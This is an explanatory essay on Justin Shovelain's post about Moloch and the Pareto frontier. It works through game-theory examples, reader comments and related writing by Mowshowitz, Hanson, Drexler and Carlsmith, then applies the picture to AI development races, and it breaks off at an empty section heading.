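# Justin Shovelain's "Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier"

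## What is the post, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, by Justin Shovelain (2020), is a short essay on why a competitive world might sacrifice the things people care about. Shovelain pictures the state of the world as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis measures how far the world achieves humanity's ultimate values, and the vertical axis measures competitiveness, meaning success at things like politics, war, persuasion and making a profit. For a long while both can rise together. Once the world can no longer improve on both, Shovelain expects it to keep becoming more competitive while achieving less of what humanity values.

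The essay appeared on 14 January 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited time and money. It is about 600 words long and has 27 karma (roughly, the site's tally of readers' votes) and 11 comments. Four of the comments are Shovelain's own replies, and one of them supplies a step that the essay leaves out. The essay contains no equations or data, and it never mentions AI, although AI safety is one of the things Shovelain works on.

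### Shovelain and two companion pieces

On his profile at LessWrong, a related forum, Shovelain says he co-founded and does research at Convergence, now usually called Convergence Analysis, which studies long-term strategy. He has also worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. His degrees are in computer science, mathematics and physics, which may explain why he uses vectors and trajectories to discuss civilisation's prospects in this post.

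Shovelain used the same kind of drawing twice more within weeks. *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*, written with Michael Aird and dated 28 January 2020, puts an arrow at each possible situation to show which way a person wants things to move. Arrows that lead in a circle show that the person's preferences contradict one another, and the mathematics of vector fields offers a way to remove the circular part.

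In February came *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories*, on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future. Shovelain and Kristoffersson again make the world a point, but their example has axes that measure its distance from two possible futures, one with "friendly" AI and one with the unfriendly kind, and history is a path that may run into either. (David Kristoffersson led the writing, and the core ideas were Shovelain's.)

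In the piece on preferences, an arrow stands for what somebody wants, but in the Moloch essay it stands for a change that people know how to make, whether or not anybody would welcome the result.

### Moloch

Moloch is an ancient god whom the Bible associates with child sacrifice. Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem *Howl* for whatever it is that fills the world with smokestacks, prisons and armies. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) turned it into something close to a technical term. He starts by asking who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them, and answers that nobody does. Describing the system as a demon with a will of its own helps a reader see how far it is from having one.

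Alexander gives many examples, from rats on a crowded island to arms races. The one with the clearest numbers is about fish farms. A thousand companies each run an identical fish farm on the same lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so with all thousand polluting, nobody makes any money. Then somebody invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. All the farms install it, the water clears, and each earns $700 a month.

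A farmer called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. He now earns $999, since he saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste. Everyone else drops to $699. The others see this and start to copy him. Once 400 farms have switched off their filters, Steve earns $600, which is less than he made when everybody filtered, and the farms that still filter earn $300.

The farmers' incentive to pollute never changes. With *k* farms polluting, a polluter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. So a farmer who then switches off a filter gains $299, for any *k* from 0 to 999, and each of the other 999 farms loses a dollar. If all thousand farmers reason this way, they end up back where they started, earning nothing.

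Steve sees this and proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999 in water that the rest pay to keep clean, and cooperation starts to break down again. As a solution, Alexander suggests that Steve declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries.

Alexander had first told the story in an older piece, reposted as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017) on Slate Star Codex, his blog at the time. He used it there to argue against people who expect voluntary deals to solve such problems, and he backed it with a real case, the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada. Fishermen heard the warnings and worried, but none wanted to catch less while competitors caught the fish they left. The collapse shows that this kind of trap can occur in real life, but not how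 often it does. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), published on 28 December, seventeen days before Shovelain's essay, is a serious dissent on how common such traps are, and describes at length how much of value has survived.

According to Alexander, the examples all involve a competition to get more of some X, in which a chance comes up "to throw some other value under the bus for improved X". Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse die out. In the end everybody has made the sacrifice, so nobody is ahead and all of them are worse off than before. Shovelain's two axes are more or less already in this description. X is competitiveness, and the sacrificed value is one of the things the horizontal axis measures.

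### The prisoner's dilemma

LessWrong's reference page *Moloch* describes Moloch in game theory terms as a bad Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a situation where no participant can do better by changing only their own choice. Some are good, such as everyone driving on the same side of the road. The standard example of a bad one, and the first on Alexander's list, is the prisoner's dilemma.

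The police hold two suspects, A and B, in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by giving evidence. Neither knows what the other will do. Each pair of numbers below shows A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does. B faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

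Each player's choice is the best available reply to the other's, so the players need not be selfish or stupid to end up here. Talking beforehand wouldn't help much, because each would promise to cooperate and then do better by breaking the promise. Mike is in the same position on the lake. Changing the payoffs does help. If somebody fines every defector 3 points, defecting against a cooperator brings 2 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector brings −2 instead of 1, so cooperation becomes the better choice in both cases. Any fine above 2 points would be enough. Likewise, the King of the Lake can make cooperation the better choice with any penalty above $299 a month.

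The argument for defection also assumes that the two players play only once. If they expect to play many more rounds, a player who defects risks retaliation in later rounds, so cooperation can last without a king.

### Pareto improvements and the frontier

Shovelain uses "Moloch" more loosely than Alexander does, to cover both failures of coordination between agents and failures of coherence inside a single agent, such as a person or an organisation that works against itself. He suggests that at least part of this can perhaps be broken down into accidents, Goodhart's law failures and what he calls conflicts of optimization. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it, as when a school teaches to the test. The essay deals only with conflicts of optimization.

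A conflict of optimization occurs when someone wants to improve more than one thing but, in practice, improving one makes at least one other worse. Shovelain's example is a limited supply of iron that can be made into swords or shields.

He gives no figures, so suppose a smith has 12 bars, a sword takes one bar and a shield takes two. After making 4 swords and 2 shields, the smith has 4 bars left, enough for 2 more swords and another shield. Making them would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes things better by at least one measure and worse by none. The term is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. At this stage, a person who cares only about swords and a person who cares only about shields have no reason to quarrel, because the smith can please both.

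Now suppose the smith has made 4 swords and 4 shields. All 12 bars are in use, and making another shield would mean melting down two swords. No Pareto improvement is possible, so this outcome is Pareto optimal. The same is true of 12 swords and no shields, 6 shields and no swords, and every other combination that uses all the iron. Together these outcomes form the Pareto frontier. On a graph with swords on one axis and shields on the other, they lie on a line that slopes downwards. Combinations that leave iron unused are below the line, and those that need more than 12 bars are above it. More iron would move the line outwards, and so would a way of making a shield from a single bar.

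"Optimal" is a misleading word here. Pareto optimality rules out only waste. It doesn't determine which of the efficient combinations anybody should want. An army with 12 swords and no shields may well lose to one with 4 of each, though both are on the frontier. Nor is every point on the frontier better than every point short of it. A smith who goes from 4 swords and 2 shields to 12 swords and no shields reaches the frontier but loses both shields.

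Shovelain calls a point Pareto optimal if there is no way to improve *all* the criteria, which is slightly looser than the usual definition. Suppose the smith also needs leather for the shields and has enough for only four. After making 2 swords and 4 shields, the smith has two bars of iron left but no leather. The smith can't make more of both, so this outcome is already optimal by Shovelain's definition. It isn't optimal by the usual one, because the smith could still make two more swords without giving up any shields. Economists call the looser notion weak Pareto optimality. The two definitions pick out the same points when the frontier slopes downwards all the way, as it does when iron is the only constraint, and the difference doesn't seem to affect anything in the essay.

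The prisoner's dilemma has a frontier too, if the criteria are the two players' payoffs. Mutual defection is not on it, because moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) makes both players better off. The other three outcomes are all on it, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the lake example, the outcome in which a thousand farms each earn zero is likewise off the frontier, because they could each earn $700 instead.

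Shovelain's title seems to conflict with Alexander's examples, in which people are stuck *short of* the frontier because they can't coordinate to reach an outcome that is better for everybody. In Shovelain's post, Moloch causes harm *on* the frontier, where no such improvements are left. The two accounts are compatible because their graphs measure different things. In the dilemma and on the lake, each number is one player's payoff. Shovelain's axes both describe the world as a whole, and one of them, competitiveness, needn't be something that anybody values for its own sake. A world could therefore be on his frontier, unable to gain in values without losing some competitiveness, even though every person in it would gladly make that trade if the others did too.

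## How does the picture work?

Shovelain separates conflicts of optimization from accidents and Goodhart's law failures. An army that pays its smith per shield may get thin shields, which is a Goodhart failure. Better knowledge would prevent that failure, but it wouldn't remove a conflict of optimization.

In a later post, *How Money Fails to Track Value* (2022), Shovelain treated money as perhaps the most typical setting for Goodhart's law, since prices reflect bargaining power and historical accident as well as what people value. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), Mateusz's write-up of Shovelain's ideas, traces every Goodhart failure to a mistake about cause and effect: which things influence which, in what way, or how large a part chance plays. Someone who knew all this and could do the calculations would always pick the best action available,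 but limited resources would still restrict their options, as a shortage of iron restricts a smith's.

### Arrows and the climb

Shovelain draws a conflict of optimization as a graph with one axis for each criterion and a point for the present state of affairs. Arrows lead away from the point, one for each known way of changing things. Each arrow leads to a new point with its own arrows, and a series of changes traces a path.

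Far from the frontier, many arrows point up and to the right, so they improve both criteria, but few do near it. Shovelain therefore expects the path to go up and to the right until it reaches the frontier, and then to move along it until one criterion wins or the two reach an equilibrium. He says this holds "with caveats", which he doesn't list. One might be that the arrows represent only *known* changes. An improvement nobody has thought of can't move the world, so the path could stop improving both criteria before it reaches the limit of what is physically possible, and instead move along the limit of what people know how to do.

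Shovelain's example is a job negotiation done well. To add some detail he doesn't give, suppose the candidate badly wants to work from home on Fridays and the employer hardly minds, while the employer needs somebody by March and the candidate is free then. Agreeing to both makes both sides happier. Once they have found all the deals of this kind, they are left with issues like salary, where an extra $1,000 a year for the candidate costs the employer $1,000. They may then go from solving problems together to haggling, even though neither has changed their aims.

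In Shovelain's terms, the available changes gradually become less positive-sum (all sides can gain) and finally zero-sum (one side gains only if another loses). He says this affects how the players in a game relate to each other as they approach the frontier, but doesn't elaborate. It would at least mean that people can stop cooperating without anyone having become greedier. "Zero-sum" is a little loose here, because the gain and the loss needn't be equal, although they are with salary.

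The frontier can also move, since it depends on background conditions. Shovelain still expects a climb followed by skating as long as the world approaches the frontier much faster than the frontier changes. A job negotiation easily meets this condition, because the two sides usually finish before the job market changes much, but it is much less obvious that a whole civilisation does.

### The slide

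Shovelain applies this to the world, with values and competitiveness as the two criteria and the path representing the course of history. He expects the slide to happen, "roughly speaking", when the world reaches maximum technology or technological change becomes slow enough, and to continue until competitiveness is at its maximum. A reader could therefore accept the whole essay and still think the slide is a long way off.

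As an invented example, let *x* be the world's score for values and *y* its score for competitiveness, with neither below zero. Suppose the world can reach any point where *x*² + *y*² is at most 100. These points fill a quarter of a disc, and the frontier is the curved edge.

The world starts at (2, 2) and gains one point of each at every step, so after five steps it is at (7, 7). That is just feasible, because 49 + 49 = 98. The next step, to (8, 8), isn't feasible, because 64 + 64 = 128. The room for joint gains shrinks quickly. At (2, 2), about 55% of the feasible area is better on both counts. At (5, 5) the share is 10%, and at (7, 7) it is about one part in 8,000.

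The slide begins when the world moves to (6, 8), which is exactly on the curve, losing one point of values and gaining one of competitiveness. It then follows the curve to (0, 10), losing the remaining six points of values and gaining only two of competitiveness. The last step, from about (1, 9.95) to (0, 10), removes a full point of values and adds only about 0.05 points of competitiveness. So a world that slides all the way must be one where a tiny competitive edge outweighs a large loss of everything else.

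Some of this comes from the choice of a circle. On a straight frontier, like the smith's, each unit of competitiveness gained would require giving up the same amount of what people value. The circle is also why that amount falls to zero at the end. Shovelain says only that competitiveness reaches its maximum, and the most competitive world possible might still keep some of what people value. The curve also doesn't determine the direction of movement, since a slide the other way, to (10, 0), fits it just as well.

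The job negotiation is an imperfect analogy for this graph. The candidate and the employer can each refuse a change that leaves them worse off, so their talks move up and to the right and end somewhere in the middle. Nobody can refuse a change on behalf of humanity's values, so the world could go straight from (2, 2) to (1, 9), which is far more competitive but worse for people, even while plenty of joint gains remain. Shovelain doesn't explain why competitive pressure would make people worse off only after those gains had run out, so the move toward the frontier seems to need an argument as much as the move along it does.

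### Is the bad outcome on the frontier or below it?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players end up below the frontier on a graph of their payoffs, like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Shovelain's graph plots criteria instead, and his world ends up on the frontier.

A single case can fit both descriptions. Suppose the world consists of two rival countries, A and B, each at (7, 7), and each can stay or move to (6, 8). Each country's payoff is its score for values, plus 2 for each point by which it leads its rival in competitiveness, or minus 2 for each point by which it trails. The table gives A's payoff first.

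| | B stays at (7, 7) | B moves to (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| A stays at (7, 7) | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A moves to (6, 8) | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each country gets more by moving, whatever the other does, so both move and each gets 6 when it could have had 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. On a graph of payoffs, the two countries have dropped below the frontier, but on Shovelain's graph they are still on it, with one more point of competitiveness and one less of values. Their gains in competitiveness cancel out, so the only net effect is the loss of values. If they took turns being ahead, each would average 6.5, which is still less than 7.

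Countries that can keep moving along the curve don't necessarily go to the end. Near a point (*x*, *y*), giving up a little *x* brings *x*/*y* times as much *y*. With a weight of 2 on being ahead, the trade is worthwhile as long as 2*x*/*y* is more than 1, so each country stops when its competitiveness is twice its score for values, at about (4.5, 8.9). With a weight of 10, they stop at about (1, 9.95). Shovelain allows for this kind of equilibrium in his general account. It is close to maximum competitiveness only when being ahead matters far more than anything else.

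Shovelain's post doesn't reconcile the two graphs this way and never mentions the prisoner's dilemma. This reconciliation also assumes that competitiveness matters only by comparison. His list includes making a profit, and profitable companies often make people better off, but benefits like cheaper goods already count on the horizontal axis if it covers everything people ultimately care about.

The economist Robert Frank had made much the same argument about arms races in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005). In his example, rival nations divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Consuming less than a rival may be unpleasant, but being less well armed could cost a country its independence. So both spend more on weapons, neither becomes more secure, and both have less to consume. According to Frank, the race happens only because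 relative position matters more for weapons than for consumption. If it mattered equally for both, the appeal of having more weapons than the rival would be exactly offset by the penalty of consuming less.

Frank thinks that ordinary households are in a similar race over houses. He reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of holiday when others get six over two weeks when others get one. If so, people will tend to work too much and buy houses that are too big. He also points out that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict. Other causes, such as easier mortgages, could also explain this growth, so the figures fit his account but don't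 prove it. His military case is closer to Shovelain's subject and rests mostly on logic.

### Surplus and allocation

In April 2020, about three months after Shovelain's post, Nisan published *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* on LessWrong, which uses a very similar graph. It plots the payoffs of two players and describes each outcome by two quantities. *Surplus* is how close the outcome is to the frontier, and *allocation* is how far it favours one player over the other.

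On the circle, surplus is the distance from (0, 0) and allocation is the angle. Moving from (2, 2) to (7, 7) raises the distance from 2.8 to 9.9 and keeps the angle at 45 degrees. Moving from there to (0, 10) increases the angle to 90 degrees and barely changes the distance. In Shovelain's account, surplus grows first and allocation shifts afterwards.

Nisan points out that cooperation and competition happen at once in the usual formulation of a game, though it is tempting to divide the game into a cooperative phase and then a competitive one. Players can still try to settle one matter before the other. Nisan calls agreeing to maximise surplus first "mistake theory", and insisting on agreeing the allocation first "conflict theory". (The names come from a distinction between people who see politics as a search for better policies and people who see it as a struggle between opposed interests.)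 The better strategy depends on how strong a player expects to be at the frontier. Players who expect to be weak there should bargain over shares early, while they can still threaten to withhold their cooperation.

If this carries over to Shovelain's graph, anyone who expects competitiveness to win at the frontier has a reason to secure protection for other values during the climb. Neither author says so, and one of Nisan's examples suggests that doing this could backfire. In March 2020 San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which tied the amount of new office space to the amount of new affordable housing. Supporters of affordable housing hoped to lock in a good allocation in advance. A reader, orthonormal, objected that fees from office construction were a major source of money for affordable housing, so the city would end up with less office space and less affordable housing.

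Another reader, FactorialCode, asked what mistake theorists do once they reach the frontier. Nisan answered that they switch to negotiating over allocation, but found this odd, because once both sides have committed to staying on the frontier, neither can threaten to walk away, so there is no basis for negotiation. Nisan suggested that in practice negotiators commit only provisionally and can still fall back on what they would have without a deal. The job candidate can do that, since there may be other jobs, but a civilisation at (6, 8) has no other world to go to.

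An anonymous reader suggested that mistake theorists think the frontier bulges outwards and conflict theorists think it bends inwards. The circle bulges outwards, so the scores add up to more at a compromise like (7, 7), where they total 14, than at either end of the curve, where they total 10. If the frontier bent inwards, the compromises would have the lower totals, and it would matter more who got their way.

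In a later review, the user abramdemski found Nisan's talk of settling one thing "first" confusing, because people who plan ahead work out the last stage of a negotiation before the earlier ones. Abramdemski preferred to ask which of the two a person thinks is more important, and expected people to lean towards conflict theory if they believe most possible outcomes are already close to the frontier. Shovelain makes a very similar remark about how players relate to each other as joint gains run out.

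Shovelain commented under Nisan's post, praising the link it drew to conflict and mistake theory and calling his own essay similar and complementary. romeostevensit replied "+1" and called the area underexplored and potentially very fruitful. In answering FactorialCode's question, romeostevensit also disagreed with Nisan about what people do at the frontier, and argued that they look for ways to push it further out and that this has worked incredibly well since the start of the Industrial Revolution.

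## Why would the world slide towards competitiveness, and what did readers say?

The shape of the circle doesn't explain why the world would move towards its top end. Ozzie Gooen raised this problem in a comment within four hours of the essay being posted, asking Shovelain why anyone should expect the world to maximise competitiveness.

Shovelain replied that what spreads spreads and what is stable is stable, and that not all of it matches humanity's ultimate values. For example, companies can get ahead by leaving other people to bear the damage they do or by wiping out their competitors, and workers can get ahead by giving up play.

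A second commenter thought this showed only that the world faces a trade-off at the frontier. In the model, the world could slide towards either end, stop partway or move back and forth. Any reason to expect competitiveness to win would have to come from outside the model. Perhaps self-interest is more common than altruism, or perhaps evolution favours whatever competes best, as the economist Robin Hanson has suggested. The commenter added that if the direction is open, altruists could try to expand the frontier or make the world more likely to slide towards what people value.

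Shovelain agreed that the model doesn't supply a direction. The direction comes from his definition of competitiveness as the statistical tendency of systems to evolve in certain ways. He compared this to the tendency of entropy to increase.

### What the concession costs

The essay uses competitiveness to mean success at politics, war and the like. In that sense, "the world will become as competitive as possible" is a prediction that could turn out false. Countries might give up war, or people might get rich and stop trying so hard. If competitiveness instead means the ability to survive and spread, the claim is nearly true by definition but much less alarming. A peaceful federation that lasted a million years because people loved living in it would count as extremely competitive.

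The alarming part therefore needs a separate claim, that what survives and spreads is mostly not what people value. Shovelain assumes this, calling it "probably true" that most ways in which systems evolve are not in line with human values. He doesn't defend the assumption beyond the few examples he gave Gooen.

The comparison with entropy doesn't explain why the world would slide towards competitiveness. Entropy increases because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones, which is why shuffling a new pack of cards never seems to put it back in order. A similar count might show that a world changing at random would drift away from what people value. But selection isn't random, because it favours whatever spreads best, however rare, so the argument is incomplete without an account of what selection favours.

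Suppose the pressures on the world add up to a push to maximise a weighted sum of values (*x*) and competitiveness (*y*). How far the world slides along the circle then depends on the weights. Maximising 4*x* + 3*y* takes it to (8, 6), and maximising 3*x* + 4*y* takes it to (6, 8). It reaches (0, 10) only if the pressures maximise *y* alone.

The last step of the slide, from about (1, 9.95) to (0, 10), increases competitiveness by only half a percent. Selection can act on an advantage that small, but slowly. Suppose two groups, one at each of these points, grow each generation in proportion to their competitiveness. If the more competitive group starts with 1% of the population, it needs about 1,800 generations to reach 99%. At the start of the slide, a group at (6, 8) competing with one at (7, 7) needs only about 70 generations to make the same gain. With human generations of 25 years, 1,800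 generations would take 45,000 years, and the rules of the competition would have to stay the same throughout.

### When competition helps

The user landfish thought the essay approximately right but pointed out that competitive pressure and the common good sometimes align, as in many markets. People also compete by forming coalitions, and some coalitions serve the public better than others. How well a coalition serves the public might have little to do with how well it competes, but landfish thought it would be weird if the two were completely unrelated.

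Shovelain agreed, though he expects a large part of competitiveness to be unrelated to the common good, especially in tough cases. He said that where the two overlap, the world may reach an equilibrium that maximises competitiveness without reducing the common good to zero.

Suppose each point of values adds half a point to a society's ability to survive and spread, perhaps because healthy people who trust each other make better workers and soldiers. Selection then rewards *y* + 0.5*x*, and the world stops at about (4.5, 8.9), the same place as the two rival countries that put a weight of 2 on being ahead. Moving to (0, 10) would lower *y* + 0.5*x* from about 11.2 to 10. This world is as competitive as it can be, in the sense Shovelain gives the word in the comments, and it keeps nearly half of the values it could have had. If each point of values adds only a tenth of a point, the world keeps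 about one point out of ten. The outcome depends a good deal on how much values help a society survive and spread, which nobody in the discussion tried to estimate.

Shovelain suspected that the overlap would shrink in a model with more dimensions, because more things would be perpendicular to one another. This is right as geometry, since two random directions in *n* dimensions typically have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 in a hundred dimensions. If selection pushed a world to the edge of a hundred-dimensional ball of radius 10, its score in another random direction would typically be within a point or so of zero.

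But human desires are themselves a product of natural selection, so values and competitiveness probably overlap somewhat, unlike directions picked at random. Perpendicular also means unrelated, not opposed. Selection that ignores values harms them only if those values use up something competitors could use instead, as Mowshowitz notes in *Moloch Hasn't Won* when summarising Alexander's case.

Shovelain also suggested that what counts as competitive may shift from one dimension to another, and that this might move it further from the common good over time. He admitted that the idea was still a bit vague. It seems more plausible than the purely geometrical argument, because desires that suited an old competition may not suit a new one.

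### Ways off the curve

Another reader, toonalfrink, saw a more hopeful side to extra dimensions. When people keep pushing back and forth between two good things, *x* and *y*, they may look stuck at the frontier, but they could still work on improving a third good thing, *z*. In the job negotiation, a candidate and an employer haggling over a $1,000 raise might notice that a training course would cost the employer $500 and be worth $1,500 to the candidate. Both would be $500 better off with the course than with the raise.

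This reminded the user MichaelA of Hanson's advice in *Policy Tug-O-War*. Hanson pictures policy debates as a few tug-of-war ropes in a space with many dimensions, where people prove their loyalty by pulling on their side's end. He advises those who actually want better policy, and can safely say what they think, to pull the rope sideways. Few people will bother to resist, and few will have considered moves in that direction, so improvements are easier to find.

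Shovelain accepted that adding dimensions is one way to remove the dynamic. But he thought people might sometimes be stuck for all practical purposes, because they don't consider every dimension at once and not every game can expand in this way. Also, a sideways pull works only while nobody else is pulling that way. If the new dimension affects who wins, competitors will soon move into it too. For example, countries that agree to limit battleships may start racing to build submarines.

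Jérémy Perret suggested moving the frontier outward. If the circle's radius doubles to 20, a world at (6, 8) can move to (12, 16) and double both scores, so all sides have an interest in the expansion. Perret cited Eric Drexler's 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which is about what happens when resources grow very fast. Drexler expects advanced AI to make such growth possible.

Drexler imagines two parties, A and B, who each start with half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50% and A takes 90% of it, B's holdings fall from 0.5 units to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and A takes 90%, B still gets 100 units, 200 times what it started with. Drexler also assumes that the benefit of resources rises with their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. An even split of the thousandfold total gives each party about ten doublings. Taking 90% instead would give A less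 than one additional doubling and risk a fight.

The more resources grow, the smaller the risk of failure needed to make grabbing a mistake. If a failed grab leaves A with only its original half unit, then after 50% growth A should still prefer grabbing to an even split unless the attempt is more than about 59% likely to fail. After thousandfold growth, an 8% chance of failure is enough that A should prefer the even split. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian goal alignment*, an essay with the same title as the talk, still held that the prospect of abundance can reduce greed and conflict even when dividing the resources is a zero-sum game.

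This argument works well for parties who want resources in order to use them, but less well for Frank's arms race, since two rivals who each have a thousand times more weapons are no safer. Drexler recognises the problem and hopes for systems that can defend a country without threatening its neighbours. Growth doesn't settle the direction of the slide either, because if only competitiveness counts, the world with the bigger circle goes to (0, 20). Still, Shovelain's prediction assumes that the frontier moves slowly, and growth as fast as Drexler describes would postpone the slide for as long as the growth lasted.

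The last commenter, branperr, made two points that Shovelain didn't answer. The first is that people have limited information and reasoning power, so they often don't know where the frontier is or which actions lead to a world they would like. The second is that optimising for profit is easier than optimising for value, so the world will tend to drift towards profit.

The second point may be a better reason to worry than the one in the essay. It doesn't depend on a frontier or on selection over thousands of generations. A company can look up its profit every quarter, but it has no comparable figure for how well it makes people's lives go. That could explain why a world would sacrifice values even while it could still gain in both values and competitiveness, which Shovelain's account doesn't explain. The problem is closer to Goodhart's law than to a conflict of optimization, though, so better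 measures of what people value would help.

### How ruthless is real competition?

Mowshowitz followed *Moloch Hasn't Won* with *Perfect Competition*, which argues that real competition must be imperfect. Perfect competition would destroy everything except what it selects for, and plenty of other things that people value still exist.

In economics, perfect competition requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information and no transport costs. Prices then fall to the cost of producing one more unit, and a seller who spends money on anything else goes out of business. Mowshowitz regards this as a useful toy model that never fully holds. He considers even farmers' markets, a common example of nearly perfect competition, highly imperfect.

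According to Mowshowitz, people conclude that Moloch must win because they imagine a world in which only the competitors change, nobody coordinates and whoever does slightly better expands, and then extrapolate from it. The 1,800-generation calculation above is an extrapolation of this kind. In practice, shocks interrupt the process. When life becomes bad enough, people stop raising children, maintaining infrastructure and defending norms. Eventually some new threat destroys the existing order, and another begins.

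Mowshowitz concedes that shocks might stop in a world with advanced and increasingly static technology, and that the danger would then be much greater. He sets this aside as a different problem, but Shovelain's essay is about that situation. Mowshowitz's explanation of why the slide hasn't happened yet is good, but it may stop applying at about the time Shovelain expects the slide to begin.

Hanson is less worried about the long run. In *Earth: A Status Report*, a reply to Alexander, he points out that competition has reigned over life on Earth for four billion years without coming close to destroying all value. He thinks the lives of creatures with brains have been worth living on average. He also thinks competition has been the only robust remedy for large systems that rot or destroy themselves, and he fears a single global authority would do both. He recommends trying solutions to bad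 equilibria on a small scale, because successes make it easier to persuade others to join.

Yet Hanson largely agrees with Shovelain about where the world is heading. He predicts that with further competition our descendants will come to value reproduction directly and abstractly. He accepts modest changes in values as good enough. For example, he wouldn't find it so terrible if people got used to communicating by text and mostly lost interest in music.

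The disagreement is about the horizontal axis. A world with little music has lost something by the standards of people today, but perhaps nothing by the standards of its own inhabitants. Shovelain's phrase "humanity's ultimate values" could mean either. Hanson's evidence from the past doesn't settle which standard to use, because evolution has kept adjusting what creatures want to fit their world. That evidence can show that competition leaves some creatures with lives they like, but not that today's values will last.

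Beren Millidge's December 2025 keynote about a future with many competing AIs, *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, gave a reason to expect more continuity. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight each other, so competition favoured kindness and the habit of punishing cheats. Fierce competition also does not always produce uniformity. Plankton compete hard in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced the rest, because other species evolve to counter any that becomes too common.

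Millidge says this depends on conditions. Cooperation is worth less to an agent that is far stronger than everyone else, and an agent with enough computing power to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit it may not need a rule against it. One commenter noted that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that humans' treatment of other species is much less encouraging.

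Joe Carlsmith examined what it would take for good values to lose in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay treats as one. In the first, which includes arms races and the polluted lake, everyone would like a way out, so coordination can in principle provide one. The second, in which competitors win *because* their values are worse, is harder to deal with.

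It isn't obvious that there would be a lasting slide towards competitiveness. Suppose one agent wants happy people and another wants paperclips. Both need resources first, so the first agent can copy how the second gets them and differ only in how it uses them. The strategy-stealing assumption, named by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that good agents can always do this. On the circle, the first agent would move to (0, 10) during the contest and return to (10, 0) afterwards. Good values would be lost permanently only if copying fails or the contest never ends.

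Carlsmith's main example of how copying could fail is an agent like a locust, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else can't copy this without destroying what they wanted. They can't make a deal with the locust either, because it likes burning galaxies. Such an agent would go to the very end of Shovelain's curve, where a world gives up everything else for half a percent more competitiveness.

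In more ordinary cases, good agents may be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie or have frail humans to protect. The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering, and reckless agents may get ahead while careful ones stop to think. For any of this to ruin the future, winners must be able to turn their gains into further power without anyone restraining them. The things people value must also be different from the things that help an agent win. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether this is true of consciousness, since any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself might be conscious.

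Overall, he thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false, and that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from locust-like agents. He also finds such constraints scary, because they could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

Answering a question after the talk, Carlsmith doubted that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A can also beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. In that case, no single vertical axis can rank every possible world, and selection might move the world in a cycle. Shovelain had similarly told Gooen that what is competitive depends on the circumstances, and he hoped people could use this to bring what is competitive closer to their values.

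## What does the picture say about AI races?

Shovelain's post never mentions AI, so readers have to make some choices of their own to apply its picture to an AI race, in which companies or states compete to build more capable AI first. The obvious choice is to put safety and public benefit on the horizontal axis and a developer's lead over its rivals on the vertical axis.

Part of the picture applies easily to AI races. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer and easier to sell, so a young AI company can improve on both axes at once. Later, such improvements become scarcer, and a rival may release a model while the company spends a month testing its own.

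The timing of the slide fits AI races badly, because Shovelain expects it once technology has matured or changes slowly, and AI is changing fast. Shovelain gives no reason to expect a slide while the frontier is moving outward that quickly.

### A frontier for this year

The picture fits better if the frontier is a short-run one, set by the researchers and computing power a company has this year, which it must divide between safety and speed. The company reaches this frontier as soon as everyone is busy. It can reassign staff in weeks, while moving the frontier takes longer because it requires hiring people and building data centres. This roughly meets Shovelain's condition that the world must approach the frontier faster than the frontier moves.

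Suppose a company can do 100 units of work in its first year, and better tools double that every year. It spends 30% of its effort on safety in the first year, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. Its safety work goes from 30 units to 40 and stays there, while its capabilities work goes from 70 to 160 to 360. The company can truthfully say that it does more safety work than at the start. But if the need for safety work grows with capabilities, each unit of safety work has to cover about four times as much in the third year as in the first.

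So a slide can happen while the frontier moves outward, provided the danger grows too. But this version doesn't have to reach the post's ending, because the company makes a new choice every year and the arithmetic doesn't force its safety share down to zero. And if every company cuts its safety share equally, none gains a lead, as with the two rival countries earlier.

### An experiment with competing messages

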